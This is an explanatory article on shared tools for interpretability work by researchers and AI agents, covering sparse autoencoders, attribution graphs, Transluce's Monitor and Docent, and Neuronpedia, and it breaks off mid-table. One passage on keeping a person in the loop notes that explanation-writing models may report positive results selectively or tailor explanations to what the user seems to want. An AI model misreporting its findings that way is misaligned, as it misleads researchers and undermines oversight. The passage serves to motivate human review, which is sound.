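# Shared interfaces for interpretability work by people and AI agents

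## What people and agents do in a shared interpretability workspace

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Training sets a neural network's internal numbers automatically, so even the people who built a language model cannot tell from its design how it adds two numbers or why it refuses a request. Researchers instead study the computation inside the model or long records of what it did. They did most of this by hand at first, but several groups have since built tools in which a researcher and a language-model agent work on the same material. A *handoff* is a point at which work passes between the person and the agent. The tools differ mainly in where handoffs occur and how much the person can see when one happens.

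### Activations and transcripts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the study of such internals mechanistic and the study of inputs and outputs alone behavioural.

The second kind of material is behavioural. An AI agent is a language model that works over many turns with access to tools such as a terminal or a web browser. A *transcript* is the full record of the messages, tool calls and results from one run, such as an attempt to repair a failing test. Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, works on transcripts. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* presents it as a platform for analysing agents' behaviour. It shows users what an agent did, but not the underlying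 activations. On a strict definition this is not mechanistic interpretability, but people and agents pass the work between them in much the same way.

The smallest unit on the activation side is the *neuron*, a single component of one of the model's feed-forward layers (the layers that transform each token's numbers separately), with one activation value per token. A neuron that takes a high value on the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere would be easy to interpret. Many neurons are harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore turned to the *feature*, a learned direction in the activations (a particular mixture of many neurons) that ideally stands for one concept. One feature might respond to investment banks and another to river banks, even if the two mixtures include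 some of the same neurons.

Most features come from one of two methods. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds the activations $h$ at one place in the model out of a short list of active features. Its encoder turns $h$ into feature strengths $z$, its decoder $D$ turns them back, and training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature strengths, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Given the activations on "river bank", a sparse autoencoder might return one feature for rivers and a few for grammar. A *transcoder* uses the same components to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as reconstructing the network's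 state and transcoders as mimicking what a layer does. Given a layer's input on the word "Digital", a transcoder would predict the layer's output using a few active features.

Neurons and features don't come with names, so they need *descriptions*, short texts that state what each one responds to, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Typically a language model writes the description after reading passages on which the feature was highly active. In the workshop talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented Monitor, an interface that applies such descriptions to puzzling model behaviour.

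*Steering* means changing a model's output by setting or shifting chosen activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that drops sound advice as soon as the patient objects. A researcher adds a direction associated with holding firm, and the assistant becomes less likely to abandon its advice. Steering can also test whether a feature stands for a concept, since turning such a feature up or down should change what the model does with that concept.

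An *attribution graph* shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Their graph runs from the words of the prompt, through features, to that output. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

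$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects the two. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it switches on, so a reader can see how much each source contributed. On the acronym prompt, features for "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right position, and these feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues gather features that play one role into a *supernode* with a single name.

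The graph describes a replacement model, which uses transcoder features in place of the original model's feed-forward layers. The replacement model can produce the same output through different computations, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model until somebody tests it there.

Analyzing transcripts requires fewer tools. A *judge model* is a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether it meets a stated criterion. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* includes the sample question of whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist. The written criterion and decision procedure make up the *rubric*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, values transcripts because they can show why an agent failed as well as how often. For example, a bug in the test environment can make a capable agent look incapable, which would not be clear from the success rate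 alone.

### Why the work needs an agent, and still needs a person

The amount of material is the plainest argument for using an agent. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, each with a value at every token. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, and the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after they prune it to the influential part. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, and an evaluation produces many of them. At its launch, Transluce compared the researcher to an explorer in a vast cavern, with teams of agents mapping the crevices.

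The explorer still has to decide what to look for. Whether three features count as one depends on the claim under study, and whether a run counts as a failure depends on what the evaluation was for, so the data alone can't settle either question. Barez and colleagues propose that humans set the criteria and automation applies them. In their proposal, automated methods extract candidates, rank them, draft explanations and run checks. People define the scope, adjust the priorities, audit a fraction of the explanations, look into failures and draw the conclusions.

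There are also reasons to keep a person at the end of the process. A model that writes explanations can make the same systematic mistake on every feature, whereas the mistakes of several human investigators would be at least somewhat independent. Models may also report positive results selectively or shape an explanation to suit what the user seems to want, and readers tend to trust a long, orderly report. One suggested safeguard is for experts to review a random sample of the explanations, say 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.

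All this makes the person a bottleneck, which Barez and colleagues list among the problems of automation. If checking an answer takes as long as finding it, the agent saves no time. Programmers face a similar problem. For Willison (2026), who writes about software development, the key skill with coding agents is confidently instructing them and then confidently verifying their changes, which need not mean reading every line. Checking is probably harder in interpretability, because a wrong description of a feature may fit every example on the screen, whereas a programmer can often write a test that a wrong change will fail.

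### One investigation, seven handoffs

The acronym prompt is small enough to follow from start to finish. Ameisen and colleagues labelled and grouped largely by hand, in an interactive viewer they built for the task. Suppose a researcher repeats the study with an agent working alongside her.

The researcher starts by *posing the question* to the agent. "How does the model write acronyms?" is too broad, because an attribution graph covers one prompt and traces back from chosen outputs. The agent can start on "What leads the model from this prompt to 'DAG'?" Choosing this question also limits the findings to one made-up organisation until the researcher tries others.

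The agent computes the graph and prunes it. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour explained. There are still far too many nodes to inspect one by one, so the agent reads their descriptions and suggests a few for the researcher to look at: the features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and some late features that promote particular letters. Here the agent is *drawing attention to candidates* for the person. The researcher can easily trust this step too much, because they will probably never open a feature that the agent left off its list.

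Three of the candidates are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different capitalisations and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as a unit because only the first letter matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. In a study of capitalisation, they might belong in separate groups. *Making the criterion precise* means settling such cases with a written rule that the agent can apply to the rest of the graph, such as "group features that share the property relevant to this prompt, promote each other, and push later nodes in the same direction". The agent brings up doubtful cases, and the researcher decides them.

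*Running the analysis* is another task the person hands to the agent. To test the "Digital" supernode, the agent intervenes in the original model, setting each member feature's activation to the negative of its original value. It then records what happens to later supernodes and to the probability of "DAG". If the graph is right, the features that promote "DA" should weaken. The result can depend on the procedure's settings. These transcoder features write to many layers, so somebody must choose the range of layers in which to intervene. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues chose whichever final layer suppressed the output most. They also held the attention patterns (which govern how information moves between tokens) at their original values. If the agent doesn't report such choices, the researcher may misread a correct number.

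The agent now reports that the "Digital" features contribute to "DAG" through the features for "DA". *Tracing a claim to its evidence* is the person's task. She should be able to open the supernode, see its members and the texts on which each is active, follow the edges, and find the intervention with its settings. A claim's *provenance* is the trail from the claim back to the data and computation that produced it. If the agent writes a fluent paragraph without provenance, she has to redo the work or accept the claim without checking it.

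Suppose she finds that one feature in the group responds more strongly to an unrelated word. That alone is not a reason to remove it. In another graph, Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature in their "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more to "synergy", because it shared the property that mattered on that prompt. If she does remove the feature, she is *correcting the work*. Changing the label on the screen is not enough, because the intervention included the removed feature and the agent must run it again.

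*Keeping the result* is the last handoff. Whoever opens the study next, whether a colleague or another agent, needs the graph, the names, the groupings, the intervention settings and the known gaps. For example, the word "National" has very little influence in this graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through the attention patterns, which their method does not explain. A saved result that omits this will look more complete than it is. Barez and colleagues ask for the same care in wording, because an analysis that can support the claim "no deception circuit among the top 10% of nodes and edges" usually cannot support "no deception circuit".

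In practice the order is looser, and the researcher can go back to her criterion or her question after a failed test. The same handoffs occur when a team studies transcripts, for instance to learn why a new version of an agent does worse than the old one.

| Handoff | Work passes | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Person to agent | Why does the new version fail tasks that the old one solved? |
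| Drawing attention to candidates | Agent to person | Pairs of runs on the same task, with the passages where they part ways |
| Making the criterion precise | Both ways | Does a run that a broken test environment stopped count as a failure? |
| Running the analysis | Person to agent | A judge model applies the rubric to every run, and the agent groups the answers by cause |
| Tracing a claim to its evidence | Agent to person | Each stated cause links to the runs and passages behind it |
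| Correcting the work | Person to agent | The person marks wrong verdicts, the rubric changes, and the judge model runs again |
| Keeping the result | Both ways | Rubric, verdicts and report stay together for the next version |

### Built-in assistants, coding agents and autonomous runs

In these handoffs, a person can work with two kinds of agent. A *built-in assistant* is a language-model component that runs inside an interface and acts only through it. One example is the assistant in Monitor, which picks out groups of neurons for the user to look at. A built-in assistant's actions appear on the screen the person is already watching, so they are fairly easy to check. But the assistant can do only what the interface supports, so it cannot compare two prompts if the interface has no way to do that.

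A *coding agent* is a general agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that writes and runs code and uses interpretability tools through their programming interfaces. A researcher might type a question about a set of transcripts into Claude Code, and the agent would write a script to select the runs, answer a question about each and group the answers. Docent now works this way, and Scribe, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a coding agent a live notebook for running experiments. Such an agent can carry out analyses that no interface designer planned for. But the evidence may end up scattered across scripts, output files and a long chat, so the researcher needs somewhere to review it. Interfaces increasingly provide that place as researchers bring their own coding agents.

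In a fully autonomous run, a person asks a question and receives a report without stepping in between. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a coordinating agent directs two specialised agents. The first extracts features and finds those that mark a category such as French text. The coordinating agent is instructed to run the entire pipeline without asking for confirmation if the user wants an end-to-end process, and never to invent its own tasks.

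The same tool can run with or without the user reviewing its plan first. Sample requests in Transluce's *Docent Agent* carefully define "actionable" and "prevalent" failures, then end with an instruction to accept the agent's reading plan automatically and generate a report. A user who includes that instruction gives up the chance to object before the analysis starts, but can still use the plan afterwards to trace a claim in the report back to the runs behind it.

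## Monitor: an assistant that picks out neurons and a search box that changes them

Monitor is a web interface in which a person chats with a language model and inspects the neurons behind its answers. Transluce released it in October 2024 for the chat version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *observatory* (2024), the tool's public code, gives its purpose as helping people "observe, understand, and steer" the model's internal computations. A built-in assistant, which Transluce calls the AI linter, picks out groups of neurons that might explain an answer. (In programming, linters flag suspicious lines of code.) The user can then change neurons by typing what those neurons are about into a search box.

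Transluce's main demonstration uses Llama's well-known tendency to answer, wrongly, that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. A user who gets this answer sees a list of neuron groups beside the chat, including one about the September 11 attacks and one about Bible verses. She types "Bible verses" into the search box, switches the matching neurons off and asks again. If the model now answers correctly, she has some evidence that those neurons contributed to the mistake.

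A month before Monitor, McGrath (2024) presented a similar interface from Goodfire in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*. It was built on sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3-8B, while Transluce used neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that well-described neurons are already useful for understanding a model, and that researchers who use them don't have to train sparse autoencoders. But neurons often mix unrelated concepts, which matters for the Bible verses.

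The public website has probably stayed online longer than most research demonstrations. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used it to study 54 moral prompts in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, which suggests that it was still running in 2026. The site was unstable under their automated traffic, so they needed several attempts and dropped a plan to repeat each prompt. Transluce published the code under the permissive MIT licence eight days after the launch, so anyone with access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the model library Hugging Face can run a copy. Development has slowed. In August 2026, Transluce's GitHub page showed that Monitor's code was last updated in March, compared with late July for Docent and June for the lab's plugins for Claude Code and Codex.

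### The descriptions behind the linter

The linter depends on descriptions that Transluce wrote in advance for every feed-forward neuron in the model. Choi and colleagues searched a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text for the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. A language model then read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a description. It did this 25 times per neuron because the quality of the descriptions varies widely. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

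The scores come from a second model, the simulator. It reads a description $h$ and a text $d$ and predicts the neuron's activation at each token, $\sigma(d \mid h)$. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations $\phi(d)$:

$$r(h) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\sigma(d \mid h),\ \phi(d)\big).$$

Choi and colleagues computed the score on 20 fresh excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and 5 random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of vague descriptions, since a simulator given the description "technical terms" will predict activity in many places where the neuron is inactive. Monitor's database keeps the highest-scoring description.

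Each neuron gets two descriptions because a neuron's activation in Llama can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, one neuron has strongly positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra" and strongly negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron while the machine had 25, and because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the machine averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34. Automation would be practical even if the machine didn't score higher. The expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so a person would need about 27,500 hours to write one description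 for each of the model's neurons. The automatic method cost about $21,000 in total.

Choi and colleagues also name two limits of the descriptions that apply to everything Monitor shows. They wrote and scored the descriptions using mostly each neuron's highest activations, so a description may be wrong when the neuron is only moderately active. The descriptions also cover what a neuron responds to, but not how the model uses it.

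### From neurons to a short list of groups

Descriptions alone don't make the material manageable. When Dasdan and colleagues collected the neurons in Monitor's default view, they got between 35,416 and 80,809 for each prompt. The linter reduces such a list in six steps:

1. A relevance classifier removes neurons whose descriptions it does not flag as interesting. Transluce tuned it on about 1,000 examples that people had labelled by hand.
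2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shortens the remaining descriptions.
3. An embedding model turns each shortened description into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings point in similar directions.
4. Hierarchical clustering merges the closest groups of vectors, step by step, until no two groups are close enough.
5. GPT-4o mini reads the descriptions in each group, writes a title, and rates how similar they are on a scale from 1 (most similar) to 7.
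6. Monitor shows the groups that have at least 3 neurons and a rating of 3 or below.

In the fourth step, the distance between two groups $A$ and $B$ is the average over all pairs of their members:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{u \in A} \sum_{v \in B} \big(1 - \cos(u,v)\big).$$

Merging stops when the descriptions in any two remaining groups have an average cosine similarity below 0.4 (a distance above 0.6). "Chapter and verse numbers" would probably merge with "quotations from scripture", while "dates in September" would probably stay separate. The rating in the fifth step is a second check, because a group can have a high average similarity and still include a few members that don't belong.

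The linter groups neurons entirely by the wording of their descriptions. It does not compute whether two neurons affect each other or push the answer in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues did check such effects when they built the "Digital" supernode, but Monitor does not test its groups this way. The size rule also means that a single neuron with an unusual description never appears in the linter's list, even if it determines an answer, and the user has to find it in the much longer table of single neurons.

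The list can also stay long. Dasdan and colleagues got between 286 and 755 groups per prompt, with an average of 575, sorted by size. This is partly because they left Monitor on its default setting, which covers every token in the conversation, including the model's whole response. A user who selects only the token where the answer goes wrong should get far fewer groups. Even then, the right group may be missing, since Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the linter sometimes fails to show informative clusters.

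### Two measures of importance

Before it can group anything, Monitor needs some way to decide which neurons count on a given prompt. It offers two.

The first is activation. Neurons work on different scales, so a value of 2 may be routine for one neuron and extreme for another. Monitor therefore divides the activation $e$ by an extreme quantile $q$ of that neuron's own values:

$$\text{activation score} = \frac{e}{q}.$$

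For high activations, $q$ is the value that the neuron exceeds on only one token in 100,000. For low activations, it is the value that the neuron falls below equally rarely. Suppose one neuron has $q = 4$ and reaches 5, while another has $q = 0.5$ and reaches 0.9. The first scores $5/4 = 1.25$ and the second scores $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, so the second ranks higher although its raw activation is much lower.

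A high score means that the neuron is unusually active, but it may still have no influence on the answer. The second measure, attribution, estimates that influence:

$$\text{attribution} = e \cdot \frac{dz}{de},$$

where $z$ is the model's score for a chosen output token. The derivative gives the change in $z$ for a small change in the neuron's activation, and multiplying by $e$ estimates how much $z$ would fall if the neuron went to zero. A neuron with activation 2 and derivative 0.3 gets an attribution of 0.6. The edges of an attribution graph have a similar form, but Monitor works on the original model instead of a replacement model, so its estimate is reliable only for small changes.

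Monitor's steering, however, makes large changes. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Do we need sparsity afterall* points out that when a researcher changes many neurons together, the combined effect is no longer the sum of the individual effects, because the network is nonlinear and its later parts compensate. So a user can't predict the effect of setting 500 neurons to zero by adding up their attributions, and has to run the model with those neurons off to see the result.

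The two measures also have opposite weaknesses. Sorting by activation favours neurons near the top of their range, where descriptions are most trustworthy, whether or not those neurons matter for the answer. Sorting by attribution favours neurons that matter, but Choi and colleagues observe that these can have activations below the range their descriptions cover. The descriptions may therefore be least reliable on the list that is closest to the cause of the answer. Monitor's users cannot easily see this on the screen, because a description looks the same at every level of activation.

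### Steering by typed query

When a user suspects that a concept is involved, she types it into the search box. Monitor compares her words with the stored neuron descriptions and selects the $k$ neurons whose descriptions match best. Neuronpedia, a public browser for features, has a similar search. In Monitor, the search leads directly to an intervention that clamps the selected neurons at a strength $\lambda$ while the model runs. Setting $\lambda = 0$ turns the neurons off, and a higher value keeps them active regardless of the text.

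Transluce uses $k = 500$ neurons to suppress a concept and $k = 50$ to strengthen one. The difference makes sense if a concept is spread over many neurons. The user would then have to suppress most of them to remove the concept, but strengthening a few dozen may be enough to bring it out, and forcing hundreds of neurons to high values would probably garble the text. Five hundred is only about 0.1% of the model's neurons, but it may still be more than necessary. If only 100 neurons have descriptions about the Bible, a search for "Bible verses" also selects the 400 with the next closest descriptions.

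With Monitor, a researcher can run an experiment by typing two words, instead of finding the neurons herself, writing code to change them and running the model again. But she is testing a phrase rather than a set of neurons she has chosen, and when the answer changes, any of the 500 neurons could be responsible.

### Why Bible verses might affect a sum

A single corrected answer is weak evidence, since almost any disturbance can flip an answer the model was unsure about. So Transluce tested the idea on 1,280 comparisons of decimal numbers.

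| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons that match Bible verses | 76% |
| Three groups of neurons together | 79% |

Without intervention, the model did little better than a coin toss. Zeroing the Bible-verse neurons gave about 270 more correct answers, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference, which rules out the explanation that zeroing any neurons helps. With 1,280 questions, chance alone could move each figure by two or three points, so the 21-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the further gain from combining three groups is not. Transluce reports the combined result as 79% in its table and 77% in its text. Both are close enough to the 76% from the Bible-verse neurons alone that the other groups may have added nothing.

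Transluce gives more than one explanation for the gain. One is that the model treats 9.8 and 9.11 partly as Bible chapter and verse, and may call 9.11 bigger because verse 11 comes after verse 8. Dates would mislead it in the same way, since September 11 is later than September 8. If this explanation is correct, the description is right and the concept does interfere with the arithmetic.

The other explanation is that the neurons also respond to things other than the Bible. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that are active on text unrelated to the Bible, and they suggest that several concepts may share one neuron. Many of the 500 neurons could respond to any number with a separator in the middle. Their descriptions would then mention the Bible because they are most active on Bible verses, even if the model doesn't use any concept of scripture when it compares decimals.

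The random control cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the Bible-verse neurons are plainly connected with numbers and most random neurons are not. A stricter control would zero 500 neurons that are just as active on the digits but have unrelated descriptions. If accuracy rose by 20 points there too, the connection with Bible verses would not be needed to explain the gain. One could also ask the model which of two verses comes later. If the neurons encode verse order, zeroing them should make those answers less accurate.

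Transluce also warns of overfitting. A user who keeps trying groups until the answers improve may find one that works for these questions and few others. The linter's list makes such a search easy, and it can include irrelevant groups. Transluce treats one group, about climbing, as a false lead. But American climbers grade routes on a scale where 5.11 is harder than 5.9, so a reader could also use that group to build a theory that would sound about as plausible as the one about the Bible.

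Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, later traced the same mistake in the same model to a different place. He found that the error depends on the format of the prompt. Asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", the model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format, wrong 95% of the time in the chat format, and always right in a plainer format. Copying the output of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) at layer 10 from a correct run into a failing one fixed the answer in all 1,000 trials. Copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward neurons fixed none.

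Sandoval's 1,000 trials of one question amount to little more than one trial, because he ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks its most likely next token. He also tried five pairs of numbers. The error appeared in two of them and the repair worked on only one of those, although he writes that it works whenever the error appears. His result also doesn't refute Transluce's, because a wrong answer depends on a long chain of computation, and intervening on either the attention heads or the neurons could correct it.

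Sandoval also asks whether the error depends on the prompt's format, a question Monitor's users are unlikely to ask. Monitor always puts the conversation into the chat format, one of the formats where the model fails, so a user can examine every neuron on the screen and never find out that a differently formatted prompt makes the error disappear.

Transluce shows two other uses, with one demonstration of each. In the first, a user asks about Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, and steering brings out knowledge missing from the model's first answer. In the second, steering changes a story about Alice and Bob. The story is fair evidence of control, since readers can check whether the typed concept appears in it. The Carlini example is harder to interpret, because strengthening neurons about a field may lead the model to attach that field to any name. Trying the same steering with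 an invented name would test whether the model already had the knowledge.

### Where the work passes easily and where it doesn't

The handoff from agent to person works best when the linter points out candidates. The user gives no instructions and doesn't need to know in advance that Bible verses could matter, which helps because few people would have thought to search for them. Since the suggestions appear in the conversation she is looking at, she loses only a few seconds on a bad one.

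Tracing a suggestion back is nearly as easy, up to a point. The user can go from a group to its neurons, from a neuron to its description, and from there to the excerpts on which it was most active. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interfaces to model internals, recommends that such tools show a summary first and details on request (progressive disclosure) and support repeated testing of hypotheses. Monitor, which is older than the survey, does both fairly well. But the excerpts are only evidence of what a neuron responds to in other texts. The group's title has even less support because, as Dasdan and colleagues note, nobody checks it against any neuron's activations.

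Monitor's users have to come up with the hypothesis themselves. The linter can show "Bible verses", but the user has to make the connection that verse 11 comes after verse 8. A commenter on Transluce's launch letter used Monitor to investigate why Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The commenter found groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, thought of "Rs" as the abbreviation for rupees, suppressed those neurons, and got the correct answer of two. The connection is clever and may be right, but people can find a connection between almost any two things, and the only evidence for this one is a single question with no random control.

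Searching descriptions by keyword can also return unrelated neurons. To count the neurons related to ethics, Dasdan and colleagues searched the descriptions for terms such as "harm", "duty" and "justice". They needed several rounds of review with a language-model assistant to find and exclude 88 neurons whose descriptions used a term in an unrelated sense, such as "justice" in "criminal justice system". Monitor's search compares meanings rather than exact words, which should avoid some of these errors. Still, a user who suppresses "justice" would have to look through 500 descriptions to find out what she had switched off.

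Even a clean match in meaning would not establish a cause. Dasdan and colleagues found that about 5% of the neurons they collected had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. On variants of the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), the first such neuron typically ranked third by activation, compared with ninth on the other prompts. They made none of the interventions needed to show that ethics plays a larger part in the model's answers to trolley problems, and they do not conclude that it does.

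The user has little control over the linter. She can't tell it that she is interested in number formats, or that a group is wrong and should be split. Choi and colleagues recognized this limitation at launch and suggested that feedback from users could guide the linter towards the concepts they want to explore. Researchers have since built models that answer free-form questions about activations, but Monitor's assistant only makes suggestions. This probably helps newcomers, because there is nothing to learn, but an expert with a specific question gets the same list as everyone else.

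The interface is most awkward for anyone who wants to study more than one conversation. Dasdan and colleagues had only 54 prompts, but they wrote two browser-automation scripts to type each one into the website and read the results off the page. One script collected the neurons and the other collected the groups, each in its own session. The model generated a new response each time, so the two lists for a prompt describe different answers. The collected data also lacked the identities of the neurons in each group and the token on which each listed neuron had been active. Dasdan and colleagues had to read Monitor's source code to find out what the default view had filtered out.

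## Feature and graph browsers: descriptions, search and access for agents

Neuronpedia, created by Johnny Lin, is a free public platform for interpretability research where groups such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish features and tools. It has had an API since March 2024, so a researcher can open a feature in her browser while her coding agent fetches the same feature as data, without having to script a browser. Neuronpedia's search covers 50 million features and other directions from many models, whereas Monitor covers the neurons of one model.

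Monitor's linter picks out candidates for the researcher, but the tools listed in Neuronpedia's *Introduction* do not include an assistant that does this. Neuronpedia's users have to search for candidates themselves or ask their own agents to do it.

### What a feature page holds

Each feature has a page with its own web address. The page shows the feature's description, the passages on which it was most active, and its density (the share of tokens on which it is active at all). It also lists the tokens whose *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, the feature raises or lowers most. These lists are called the positive and negative logits. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$, the feature's direct effect on that score is roughly proportional to $u_t \cdot d$. A feature that is active on "Merry" might have "Christmas"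 near the top of its positive logits.

A reader can also type a sentence into a test box and see where the feature is active. This helps when descriptions disagree. One feature of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has two descriptions on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "references to high density or concentration", and GPT-4o mini as "references to population density and its implications". Testing a sentence about the density of lead would give the reader a good idea of whether the second description is too narrow. Neuronpedia shows the method and model that produced each description next to it, and a label on the second shows that an account called "bot" requested it.

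According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, people can vote on feature descriptions, write their own, comment on features and add them to lists. A language model has also scored some descriptions out of 100, with details of how it arrived at each score.

### Searching descriptions and searching activations

Neuronpedia has two kinds of search. The first compares the user's words with the stored descriptions by meaning, much as Monitor's search box does. The second, "search via inference", runs text the user chooses through the model and returns the features most active on it.

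Suppose a researcher wants to find features for sarcasm. Searching descriptions for "sarcasm" returns only the features that a language model described with that word, so she will miss a sarcasm feature described as "exclamations in reviews". If she runs "Oh great, another meeting" through the model, she can find that feature regardless of its description, but she will also get features for meetings, commas and the openings of sentences. She could then run a sincere sentence of the same form and discard the features that appear for both. A coding agent is well suited to this comparison because it can run fifty sentences of each kind, while a person might try three.

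### Descriptions that take account of the next token

Neuronpedia's older method for describing features relies on the passages where a feature was most active, and it often fails when the feature's main effect is on the next token. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that is active just before the number 8. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet described this feature only as "citation numbers".

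Lin's replacement also gives the language model the tokens that come immediately after the most active ones and the feature's top positive logits. If the following tokens have a pattern, the model answers with "say" and the pattern. In this case every following token was "8", so the new description is "say 8". The positive logits didn't help because they were unrelated to the number. For another feature, the positive logits were enough. The older method had produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, but the top logits were all cities, so the new description is "cities".

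The new method also calls for short answers and includes examples of padding to avoid, such as "tokens related to the word". One description shrank from 23 words to one, "sounds". Short descriptions are easier to read on a crowded attribution graph, and Neuronpedia made them the default there for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B.

The positive logits partly show how the model uses a feature, which Monitor's descriptions leave out. But a reader who sees only "cities" can't tell whether the feature is active on city names or makes the model more likely to produce one. Lin warns that the method may do worse on subtle patterns in longer texts, although he had not found a case. He gives individual examples but no average scores, so it is unclear how often the new descriptions are better.

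The method also uses only the positive logits. On one feature's Neuronpedia page, these look meaningless ("unknownFields", "ThroughAttribute"), while the negative logits include "key", "important", "crucial" and the Dutch and Japanese words for "important". The feature seems to make the model less likely to call something important, which would probably be missed without the negative logits.

Some models need their own method for generating descriptions. For an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, existing methods gave descriptions such as "snippets of code", which applies to all of the model's input. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a method written for Python that gives more specific descriptions, such as "for loop and its iterable".

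### Building a graph by hand

In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, open-source code for computing attribution graphs that users can view on Neuronpedia. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by mid-June. One of Lin's examples is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

To create a graph on Neuronpedia, a researcher clicks "New Graph", chooses a model and types the prompt. The graph appears a few seconds later. She can prune it with a node threshold, which is the share of the total influence that the remaining nodes must cover. Neuronpedia keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches this share. If five nodes had 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence, a threshold of 0.8 would keep the first three, which cover 85% together. A lower threshold makes the graph easier to read but hides more of the weak contributors.

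She then points at the nodes to read their descriptions, and clicks on one to see the same kind of evidence as on a feature page. She pins the nodes that seem to matter, which collects them in a smaller subgraph, and groups some of them into supernodes with names such as "Texas". Language models can now do some of this grouping and naming. On the Dallas prompt, the result is a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "capital" to "Austin".

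Since August 2025, users have been able to test such a chain by steering nodes and supernodes on the graph page. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" supernode, and the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" supernode instead, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. He then added a feature for California that wasn't in the graph, and the model answered "Sacramento".

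Lin considers the first two results "pretty strong evidence" for the chain, though not proof. The California test is stricter because the hypothesis predicts one exact answer, whereas the capital of almost any other state would have fitted the second test. But Lin recommends choosing the added feature from the later layers, and a late feature might promote "Sacramento" directly instead of replacing Texas in the chain. The researcher can check for this in the feature's positive logits. She should also try other prompts, since all three results come from one sentence.

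In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a type of graph from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The original graphs don't explain attention, but these also have nodes for it. According to Lin and colleagues, a panel next to the graph lists the pairs of features that lead the model to attend from one token to another. At launch, users could generate these graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

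When the researcher finishes, she saves the subgraph and copies its link. A colleague who opens the link sees her groups and names and can click through to the features behind them.

### What a coding agent can do on the site

According to Neuronpedia, all its functions are available through its API or its Python and TypeScript libraries. The documentation for the individual tools supports this claim for most of what a person can do in the browser.

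| Action | Person | Coding agent | How the other one sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a feature | Opens its page | Fetches the same data in machine-readable form | Both use the same feature ID |
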